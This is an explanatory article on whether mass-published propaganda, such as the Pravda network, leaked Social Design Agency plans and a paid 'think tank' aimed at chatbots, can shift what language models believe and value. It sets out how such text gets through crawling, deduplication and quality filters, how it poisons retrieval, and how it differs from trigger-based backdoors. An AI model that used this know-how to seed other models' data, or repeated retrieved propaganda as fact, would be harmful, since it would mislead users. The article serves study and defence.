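# Can mass-published propaganda change what AI models believe and value?

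## What is narrative saturation, and why might it affect a model?

Narrative saturation means publishing one version of events in so many copies and variants that it makes up a large share of the available text on the subject. A government, company or movement could do this to try to make future models repeat its version. Large language models write by predicting which piece of text comes next, and they learn to do this from an enormous body of writing. Developers collect much of that writing from the open web, where anyone can publish.

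A related term, LLM grooming, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), published on 26 February by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The project studied the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, and suspected that the sites' main audience was software rather than people. It defined LLM grooming as the mass publication of propaganda so that language models take it up. It distinguished this from mass saturation, which means filling the web so that human readers meet a story often enough to believe it. The term LLM grooming reached the general press within two weeks, in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

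### How a model is made

The raw material for training is usually a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known public archive of such pages is Common Crawl. Each of its monthly releases contains roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Before training, developers remove duplicates, discard pages that score badly on automated measures of quality, and decide how much to take from each kind of source, so a page can be in Common Crawl for years without being used to train a particular model.

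Most companies don't disclose the rest of the recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of developing its open models. They started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it, repeating some of the text they rated highly. A model can therefore train on more or fewer copies of a text than exist on the web.

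Pretraining came first and was by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as a bridge between the stages before and after it, though developers use the term "midtraining" loosely. A further 50 to 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle long documents.

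Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Ettinger and colleagues used example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its own attempts pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. Developers mostly choose or generate that data specifically for post-training, so a propagandist with a website has the best chance of getting text into the pretraining data.

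A released model's weights don't change unless someone trains it further. But many chatbots can use newer material through retrieval, in which the system searches the web while answering and gives the model the pages it finds along with the user's question.

### Why the frequency of a claim matters

Suppose that the training text contains the words "The cause of the explosion was" a hundred times. Ninety times the next words are "a gas leak", and ten times the next word is "sabotage". During pretraining the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually came next. If it gives "a gas leak" the probability *p* and "sabotage" the rest, its average penalty is

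L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest where 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. It is 0.69 at even odds and 0.47 at 99 per cent confidence in the leak, so too much confidence in the majority version also raises the penalty. The model does best by reproducing the split in its data, regardless of what caused the explosion. If someone now publishes ninety more pages that blame sabotage, there are 90 pages for the leak and 100 for sabotage, and the best value of *p* drops to 0.47.

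For any context, the ideal prediction for a token is likewise the number of times it follows that context in the data, divided by the number of times the context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares this ideal with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. The models matched the frequencies almost perfectly on about 20 per cent of the sampled contexts, and the match generally improved with size and training. Izzo balanced the sample across short and long, rare and common contexts, so the figure is not a share of ordinary text. On many other contexts the models deviated considerably, particularly on common contexts with many different continuations, which a disputed subject may well produce.

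The same claim appears in thousands of wordings, and a model has to generalise across them rather than count sentences. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour the truth when true and false answers are equally frequent. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would split its probability evenly. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, models with 86 million weights put 59 per cent of the probability on the correct one, while smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the preference vanished at every size in the main experiments, although models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different design.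 A propaganda campaign that sticks to one story looks more like the consistent rule than like random error. Results from small models trained on mathematics may not apply to large models trained on news, but they give no reason to expect that training alone will remove a falsehood repeated consistently.

More hopefully, a model may learn to tell which pages are unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore improve its predictions by tracking whether the current page has been wrong so far. It might then learn a propaganda story as the sort of thing unreliable sites publish, and leave it out of its answers elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, because a "false" label in this kind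 of corpus marks an event that did not happen, and an honest article may mention such events. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) also points out that pretraining typically gives the model no information about a text's source or date. The model has only the cues on the page, and a campaign that imitates ordinary news gives fewer signs that it is unreliable.

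The important quantity is a story's share of the text on its own subject. Ten thousand articles of 600 tokens each come to six million tokens, about a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. But if everyone else had published only a thousand pages on the subject, the articles would make up ten of every eleven pages about it, assuming they survived the removal of duplicates. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable coverage a data void.

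### Training and retrieval

A published page can affect a chatbot's answer by being in its training data or by turning up in a search. Andreyeva describes a clear case of the second in *Taming the Machines*. On 20 November 2025 a site in the Pravda network reported that investigators searching the home of a friend of Ukraine's president had found jewels stolen from the Louvre. Andreyeva asked four chatbots about the story while it was too new for any model to have learned it in training. Perplexity said it was true and cited pro-Kremlin sites, which it must have found by searching. A week later Perplexity called the story an unverified rumour.

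Errors of this kind are comparatively easy to fix, because the company can immediately block the offending site from its search results. Text in the training data is harder to deal with, because after training its influence is a slight change spread over billions of weights. DFRLab holds that the only remedy is to retrain the whole model. That may be too strong, since developers can also correct a model with further training, but *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that it is hard to remove a specific influence without damaging the model. Retraining is expensive even on a modest scale. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost some $2.75 million.

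Companies often replace their models, so Alena Radina, in a short piece for UTS (2025), doubted that groomed behaviour is stable. But whether the behaviour lasts depends on the replacement's training data. A successor that learns from a newer web crawl will be trained on the same pages, and probably more of them, unless someone has filtered them out.

Public discussion often conflates the two mechanisms. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the monitoring company NewsGuard, wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, while *LLMs grooming or data voids*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, uses the term grooming for both training data and search indexes. If a chatbot repeats a false story with search on, this is very little evidence about its training. To learn about the weights, a researcher has to turn search off or use a model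 without it.

### Beliefs, stances and values

The shallowest change that saturation might cause is in a model's factual beliefs, meaning here only its stable tendencies to treat one claim as more likely than its rivals. For example, a model might come to believe the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Researchers could test this by training only one of two copies of a model on documents repeating the story, then asking both copies the same questions in wordings that the documents never used. Different answers would be good evidence of a changed belief. Reciting an article would not be enough, because a model can complete a text word for word and still call its claims false.

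Measurements can also mislead if they compare the truth with each version of a lie separately. If a model gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten versions of a lie, the truth is ten times as likely as any one version, even though the model is evenly split between truth and falsehood. Krestnikov instead divides the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the correct answer and every false variant. In the models that put 59 per cent on the correct solution by this measure, the correct solution won 87 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons.

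An evaluative stance is how favourably a model describes a person, government, policy or practice. To test for a change, Waight and colleagues gave an open model additional pretraining on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. They put questions about Chinese politics to the model before and after, and had a judge pick the answer more favourable to the government. If the training had no effect, the new model should win about half the time. They also trained copies on other Chinese news and on general Chinese web text, to separate the effect of the scripts from that of simply reading more Chinese. One of the questions was "Is China an autocracy?" The original model answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called China a democracy. (The question is partly one of fact, and the line between belief and stance is often blurred in this way.)

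A value is more general than either. It is a tendency to give weight to certain considerations, such as order, loyalty or individual freedom, across many situations, including ones the training text never mentioned. If a model trained on thousands of articles praising one government for closing newspapers now defends that government's press policy, its stance has changed. If it also advises a head teacher to shut down a student magazine that criticised the school, and makes similar choices in a company, a family and an invented country, its values have arguably changed too. A test for changed values has to cover many kinds of situations, and it should include what the model does when carrying out a task as well as what it says when asked for its opinion.

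Evidence that a model has changed in a shallow way does not show that it has changed more deeply. A model may treat a false report about a protest as true without describing the police more favourably, and it may overpraise one government without becoming more deferential to authority in general.

### Backdoors, campaigns and media systems

Saturation is different from a backdoor, though the two are easily confused. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. DFRLab supports its warning about propaganda with an October 2025 experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment tested a backdoor. An attacker who invents a trigger writes all the text in which it appears, so no other training data contradicts that text. A propagandist writing about a war competes with everyone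 else who writes about it, and wants to influence the model's answers to ordinary people's ordinary questions.

Saturation can also influence models without anyone planning it. In the explosion example, where ninety pages blamed a leak and ten blamed sabotage, a campaign could make the counts equal by publishing eighty more pages about sabotage. A censor would also make them equal by deleting eighty pages about the leak, perhaps without knowing that language models exist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports this problem in Russian-language web pages. Most of these come from Russia, where the law suppresses statements that contradict the official line on certain subjects, so the remaining text tends to give a single view. The developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic, as well as screening for state propaganda.

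Waight and colleagues compare the effect of such a media system to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a training set, but add that the effect need not be intended. They believe state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, and they worry that governments will now start to pursue it on purpose.

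## Who is publishing at scale, and are AI models the intended readers?

Some organisations deliberately try to influence what AI models say. Leaked planning papers from a Moscow contractor include a monthly target for "training" AI platforms, and an American advertising firm sells a service meant to change how chatbots describe its clients. The evidence is less direct for the Pravda network, the largest known publisher. Researchers have inferred its purpose mainly from how its websites look and behave, but most features that make a page easy for an AI company to collect also help it rank well on Google.

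### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, gave the first public account of the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The report covers 193 websites on shared infrastructure. Of these, 147, the earliest from 2013, carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and addressed Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five, which had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names, began publishing in June 2023. They targeted Western countries that supported Ukraine, in English, French, German, Polish and Spanish. VIGINUM calls all 193 sites "Portal Kombat", while "Pravda network" usually means the last five and the many that followed them.

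Software fills the sites entirely with material copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translating it where necessary and publishing around the clock. One French page, copied from the Russian agency TASS, mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". The network cites TASS more than any other news organisation, with 136,000 mentions in the dataset behind DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, but the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) found that as much as 75 per cent of the material came through Telegram.

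By early 2025 the network had spread to 140 subdomains (separate sites under one main address) aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst. The new languages included Basque, Catalan and Welsh. The Wikipedia article *Pravda network* cites an investigation by *The Times* that found more than fifty languages. Linguists detected the influence of biblical text in the Scottish Gaelic pages, presumably because the translation software was trained on it.

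Both investigations traced the Pravda sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. Archived pages of two early sites displayed TigerWeb's logo, and the company's website shared a Google advertising code with 14 of the sites. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 for a state-owned company that built the web portal of Crimea's Russian-backed government. These connections don't show who pays for the sites.

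The European Union has since sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko, with little visible effect on output. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how more than twenty of the sites ran the same unsupported story in early February 2026, claiming that Ukraine's president had confessed to the Belgian prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic".

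### How much does the network publish?

The most widely quoted figure is 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez used it in NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and credited the American Sunlight Project. But the project had not counted the articles of 2024. It picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published during 48 hours in January or early February 2025, and got an average of 213.4 articles. It then scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. (Its published total of 20,273 articles per 48 hours is actually 95 times the average rather than 97 times, which makes little difference.)

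The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of only ten sites. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the project thought its estimate was probably too low.

Several other groups have published counts. Pulse-Z reports daily figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. *The Data Behind the Russian "Pravda" Disinformation Network*, by the media-monitoring company Sensika, examines three months of output. The last column below converts counts to daily rates where the source does not give them.

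| Count | Period and coverage | Articles | Articles per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM | 23 June to 19 September 2023, five sites | 152,464 | about 1,700 |
| ISD, in Pulse-Z | 2024 | – | about 6,000 |
| Sensika | December 2024 to March 2025, 45 countries | 643,601 | about 7,000 |
| American Sunlight Project | January and February 2025, estimate from ten sites | 20,273 in 48 hours | about 10,000 |
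| *The Times*, in *Pravda network* | February 2025 | over 350,000 | at least 12,500 |
| ISD, in Pulse-Z | May 2025 | – | up to 23,000 |

Most of the disagreement arises because the counts cover different dates and the network was growing fast. ISD's rate for 2024 implies about 2.2 million articles that year. The totals for the network's whole life are consistent with this. DFRLab counted more than 3.7 million articles, and CEDMO examined over 4.3 million in a study whose data ran into 2025. If 3.6 million had appeared in 2024 alone, DFRLab's total would leave only about 100,000 for all other months combined, fewer than the original five sites published in the summer of 2023. Unless DFRLab's dataset missed a great many articles, over two million is the better figure for 2024, and 3.6 million is a fair estimate of the annual rate at the start of 2025. The 23,000 a day was a peak, so multiplying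 it by 365 would overstate the output for 2025.

These figures all count pages, and there are far fewer distinct stories. The American Sunlight Project found the same English text on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and a new language menu lets one article appear in English on dozens of sites. This duplication matters a lot for training a model, because developers try to remove duplicates first.

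### Are the Pravda sites meant for people?

Few people visit the Pravda sites. The five original sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to VIGINUM. The later site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. By comparison, the Russian state broadcaster RT has 14.4 million visitors a month, according to NewsGuard. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the Pravda sites had eight subscribers or fewer.

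The American Sunlight Project suspected that the sites' audience was mainly automated, partly because the sites were hard to use. They had no search function, their home pages often stopped scrolling, and photographs overlapped the text. Chinese articles misspelled BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. The project reasoned that publishers who wanted human readers would have fixed these faults and advertised the sites, as Russia has done with RT. It also found the timing suspicious because it dated the network's start to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched.

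The timing is weak evidence that AI models are the intended readers. The 41 sites for Ukraine date from April to December 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT's release, and already looked much like the Pravda sites. DFRLab found that the older and newer sites used the same internal software to display articles. Shevchenko was already building a news aggregator in 2011. Chatbots therefore can't have inspired the basic method, though they might have inspired the expansion of 2024 and 2025.

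Poor design is not strong evidence either, because a contractor paid for volume would also have little reason to fix the scrolling. Some of the operators' choices make more sense if they wanted human readers. They opened accounts on Telegram, X and Bluesky. They registered new sites about two months before the European and Georgian elections of 2024, and a section for the United States appeared the day before its presidential election. A page published the day before a vote might reach voters through a search engine, but it would be too late to enter the training data of any chatbot they consulted before voting.

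Low traffic also understates the human audience, since people can find the material elsewhere. VIGINUM found that the French site ranked poorly in Google searches for general terms such as "France Ukraine" but could rank first for narrow queries about current events. On French Wikipedia, an editor added two of its articles to an entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea one day after the entry was created. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* adds that search engines treat a link as a sign of relevance even when the linking page refutes the story, so debunkers can accidentally raise the network's ranking. The American Sunlight Project itself listed human persuasion among the possible motives and said an operator could have several at once.

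DFRLab nevertheless wrote in April 2026 that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. Some evidence for this is that the sites give crawlers a full directory of their pages, which makes them quick to copy, but websites commonly provide such directories for search engines. The operators quite likely welcome AI models as readers now, but the public evidence does not justify near-certainty that they built the network for these models.

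John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has been much more explicit. At a round table there on 27 January 2025, which Russian media put on YouTube, he complained that AI models had learned from Western media and therefore favoured the West. By spreading Russian narratives through many channels, he said, "we can actually change worldwide AI." This is good evidence of what Dougan wants, but weaker evidence about TigerWeb. Although the Pravda sites have repeated his fabrications, NewsGuard does not describe him as their operator, and the network was already publishing thousands of articles a day when he spoke. In November 2023, President Putin had similarly accused Western generative models of ignoring Russian culture, but he proposed more Russian research on AI, not tampering with other countries' models.

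### The Social Design Agency papers

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its role in Kremlin-directed disinformation. In June 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation of 73 leaked files from the agency, dated between May 2023 and April 2026. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Project 2026, the agency's plan to build its own reference sites, news outlets and think tanks in several languages so that search engines and chatbots would draw on sources it controlled.

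There are good reasons to think the files are genuine, although most bear no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style were consistent with SDA's work, and some of the proposals resemble SDA papers that the US Justice Department and European media disclosed in 2024. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to check 42 websites that appear in screenshots of the operation's publishing system. They confirmed that all 42 had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address that the files also mention. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* traces leaked SDA material to a communications platform that SDA staff shared with Kremlin employees. In the chats that Bloomberg read, a Kremlin official named Sofia Zakharova discusses funding and approvals.

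The largest project in the files is aimed at Germany. Bloomberg reports that, according to a planning paper dated 15 January 2026, the agency had created 200,000 web pages. The paper set monthly targets of 100 edited articles for search engines and six AI platforms to "train" with edited articles. The German news portal T-Online also obtained SDA documents, but its account, as summarised in osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, describes a clone of Wikipedia that would contain over 200,000 pages. The servers were running but the websites were still in preparation, and the monthly targets were 500 edited articles and 200 optimised for search. The two outlets may have relied on different documents. Since the paper Bloomberg saw did not name the sites, the 200,000 pages are best treated as a plan or a contractor's claim.

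Even if all the pages exist, most may contain no propaganda. A cloned encyclopedia starts with the text of the original, and at 500 edits a month the agency would alter 6,000 pages in a year, or three per cent of the total. Unlike the Pravda network, the project would add little to the quantity of pro-Kremlin text, but the accurate pages around each false one might lead readers to trust the site and help it pass the automated filters that AI companies use. Ruwiki, an openly Russian copy of Wikipedia that began in 2023, is a precedent. Its editors changed the pages that mattered to the Kremlin, and their version calls the 2022 massacre at Bucha a "provocation".

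It's unclear what the agency meant by "train". An outsider can only publish text and hope that OpenAI collects it for training ChatGPT. A quota of six platforms a month doesn't fit pretraining, which companies carry out on their own much slower schedules. The quota would make more sense if staff were pasting articles into chatbots or checking whether the chatbots had begun to cite them. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official who now works with the Atlantic Council, told Bloomberg that the method is to flood the web with pages that refer to one another, to reach search engines and chatbots indirectly.

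The agency also targeted human readers. Its proposal for Armenia, dated two months before the June 2026 election, included a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes on a leading politician's page. Editors would watch which pages drew the most readers and insert their own material there, and the agency expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company had recently suspended. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the target of many false Russian stories, won the election easily. The agency's files show that it also tracked a false report that President Zelensky's mother had acquired two flats in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that the agency put the story's audience at about 86 million views.

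These papers are much stronger evidence of intent than anything known about the Pravda network, because the people doing the work wrote that AI platforms were a target. But the agency has an interest in impressing its government clients, so its claims about what it has built deserve less trust than its stated aims.

### Operations with no known aim at models

The International Burke Institute, a website registered in February 2025 that posed as an Israeli research centre, does not appear to have been built for chatbots to read. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had blocked a group of probably Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. The operators used ChatGPT as a writing tool, giving it instructions in Russian and asking for posts in English and German that hid their origin. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*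 ends with the words "on ChatGPT", which might wrongly suggest that the chatbot's answers were the target.

The fullest account of the case is a Ukrainian news report, *Российская ботоферма использовала ChatGPT для манипуляций* ("A Russian bot farm used ChatGPT for manipulation"). The institute claimed to work with Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Of 36 articles that investigators examined, 34 were copied from sources such as Cambridge University Press, and one article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Germany's "traffic light" coalition appeared as the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light. The operators placed an invented "sovereignty index" among the plagiarised work, which praised Russia's autonomy and marked down France, Germany and the United States.

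All the publicity the report describes was aimed at people, through X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The social media posts reached few people, though the operation's Telegram channels each gained 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers. OpenAI saw the case as part of a trend towards using AI to fake authority as well as to produce text. A model might learn from such a site by accident, but nothing in the report suggests that the operators intended this.

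Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that Google's threat analysts identified in 2024, distributes Chinese state media under other names. DFRLab found that most of the firms' pages load the article text only after a browser has run a program, so a simple crawler such as Common Crawl's saves an empty page. The firms would probably have noticed this if they were writing for training data, which suggests that AI models are not their intended readers.

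### A campaign addressed to chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy makes much less effort to hide its backers. Israel pays for it and the American advertising firm Piro runs it, according to *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month. Its website names the party responsible at the foot of every page and says that each article goes onto a public register at the US Department of Justice.

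The format suits a chatbot searching for answers. Every headline is a question that a user might ask, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?", and the text beneath it cites real sources without linking to them. No article has a named author. Gault ran three articles through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, and it classified everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. The site also has a file called llms.txt, a plain-text guide that some websites provide specifically to help language models read them. This file is stronger evidence that AI models are the intended readers than the page directories on the Pravda sites, which any search engine can use.

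Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization, which finds where a client's story is thin or missing online and strengthens the material that AI systems find there. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn, "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's." That was a pitch to commercial clients, and Piro did not answer Gault's questions about the institute, but the pitch and the llms.txt file together leave little doubt that AI models are the intended readers.

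Piro mostly describes retrieval, since its website refers to a model "deciding whether to cite you". The same articles could later enter training data, but a client would see results from retrieval much sooner.

The volume of publishing and the intentions of the SDA and Piro are well documented, but neither shows that the effort succeeded. The SDA's monthly targets measure staff activity, and a platform that the staff had "trained" might still give the same answers as before.

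## How much of this text reaches training data?

Only a small part of what a propaganda network publishes is likely to reach a training corpus, the final collection of text used to train a model. Crawlers skip most pages on very large sites, and filters then discard most of what the crawlers save. But the losses vary greatly with the kind of page and the developer's methods, and outsiders can measure them only for public archives and published filters.

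### From web page to corpus

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, finds new addresses by following links and reading sitemaps, the page directories that many websites provide. It saves a random sample of each site's pages rather than the whole site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The engineer Sebastian Nagel, replying to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, said that the size of the sample depends on the site's position in the web's network of links. That position is measured by harmonic centrality, the sum of 1/*d* over all other sites, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to this one. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, had earlier explained that large sites are limited because the crawler could never fetch all their pages.

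Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a robots.txt file. Compliance is voluntary, but CCBot complies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable news with sites it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023. Between 40 and 50 per cent of reputable sites completely blocked CCBot, compared with under 5 per cent of misinformation sites.

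When reputable articles are closed to crawlers and propaganda is open, propaganda's share of the archived text on a disputed subject rises without any effort by the propagandist. For example, if reputable sites and propaganda sites each publish 100 articles about an event, but the crawler can collect only half of the reputable articles and all of the propaganda, then propaganda makes up two thirds of the archived articles instead of half.

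CCBot saves the raw HTML, which is the code a server sends when someone opens a page. It doesn't run the programs in that code, so it misses anything a browser would load afterwards. The developer then uses another program to extract the readable text and remove menus and other clutter.

Filtering comes next, and Olmo 3 is the best-documented example. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from December 2024. They removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything not in English. They then removed duplicates, scored the remaining pages for quality and chose how much to take from each topic.

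| Stage of preparing Olmo 3's web text | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After the rules and the language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About 1.2 per cent of the original documents contributed to the final mix. A typical page had a better chance than this suggests, because the count of original documents includes a page again each time Common Crawl saved it.

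Removing duplicates should eliminate much of the Pravda network's output, since dozens of its sites can carry the same English text. But the procedure compares wording rather than meaning, so two separately written articles that make the same false claim both stay in the training data.

The quality filter doesn't check facts either. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to score text higher if it resembles chatbot conversations or answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and lower if it resembles ordinary web pages. A clear, well-organised falsehood can therefore score highly.

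In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much deliberately faulty text gets through the filters used to build training datasets. They used text from Poison Fountain, a service run by some opponents of AI that supplies crawlers with fluent but faulty documents. About 70 per cent of the text documents that the team checked by hand contained a false statement, broken logic or a similar defect. The team rebuilt the filters behind three public datasets and ran the service's text through them. The filters of DCLM-baseline passed 0.1 per cent of it, those of FineWeb 13.0 per cent, and those of C4, an older Google dataset, 50.8 per cent. None of the filters removed a document because of its errors. The share of the same text that reaches training data can therefore differ greatly between developers.

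### The DFRLab audit

DFRLab searched the web archive Common Crawl for propaganda and published its results in April 2026. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had begun to rank the site more highly. Links from other websites could have caused this. CheckFirst had found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia by March 2025.

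The 40,000 pages are a small part of what the site had published. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst's recount found 15.0 million articles across the whole network up to 28 October 2026, including 2.4 million on the main English site. (Only about three million of the 15.0 million date from before 2025, further evidence that the widely quoted 3.6 million for 2024 is too high.) About a third of the network's articles appeared in 2026, after DFRLab's count. If the English site grew at the same pace as the rest of the network, it had roughly 1.5 million articles in late 2025, and Common Crawl had saved between 2 and 3 per cent of them.

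DFRLab also tested whether a model had trained on any such text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If the model reproduces the rest, it has very probably trained on that text. DFRLab used a base model, which has not been through post-training, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

DFRLab couldn't test the model on the Pravda sites because its knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of their articles came later. Instead, DFRLab gave it part of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023, which DFRLab thinks is the likely reason.

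That explanation is doubtful because Meta removed repeated captures before training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It kept only the latest version of the page at each web address, then removed near-identical documents across the whole dataset. If the 17 captures were all of RT's own page, at most one copy would have remained. The model may have learnt the text from other sites that reprinted it within longer pages. Meta also excluded domains that it ranked as harmful under its safety standards. The paper does not list them, so it's unclear whether RT's own pages were in the training data.

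*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can produce some kinds of text word for word without having seen them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment, removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data. But the published examples include the alphabet and a list of US presidents with their terms of office, which a model can work out from similar passages. A news article is much harder to guess, so Llama almost certainly trained on RT's wording, whichever website it came from.

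The test gave a different result for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, yet DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's text. Meta's filters may have removed the site before training. But the model could also have trained on every page and still failed the test, because models do not memorise most of their training text, particularly text that appears only once or twice. It might even have learned the site's claims without being able to reproduce a single article. The result therefore doesn't prove, as DFRLab says it does, that archived pages don't always reach a model.

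The test also found nothing from Glassbridge's articles, which load only in a browser and so are missing from Common Crawl's copies of the pages. But the public relations firms in the group also carry paid press releases as ordinary text, and some of those did reach the training data. The model could reproduce, almost verbatim, a March 2023 release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary on the Iraq War. When given the names of companies in other releases, it also produced their phone numbers and web addresses. Press releases commonly appear on many sites at once, so these results don't show how well the model memorizes text from a single source.

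DFRLab concluded that propaganda has "already compromised" the training data of language models. There is good evidence that one 2024 model's training data included one RT article and one CGTN press release. But the team reports on only a handful of texts, chosen because they were interesting, so the results don't show what share of propaganda articles a model has memorised. The audit shows only that a public archive contains the Pravda network's pages, and it did not run those pages through any filters.

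The filter tests by Zhang and colleagues give a very rough estimate of how many Pravda pages would pass. In a random sample of Common Crawl pages, 0.2 per cent passed DCLM-baseline's filters, 8.7 per cent passed FineWeb's and 15.3 per cent passed C4's. These filters keep only English pages, which made up 28 per cent of the sample, so the rates for English pages were roughly 0.7, 31 and 54 per cent. If Pravda pages pass at the same rates as other English pages, the 40,000 in the archive would supply roughly 300 to 22,000 documents, or fewer if many are near-copies of each other. On the same assumption, a corpus would contain at most about 1.5 per cent of the articles the site had published.

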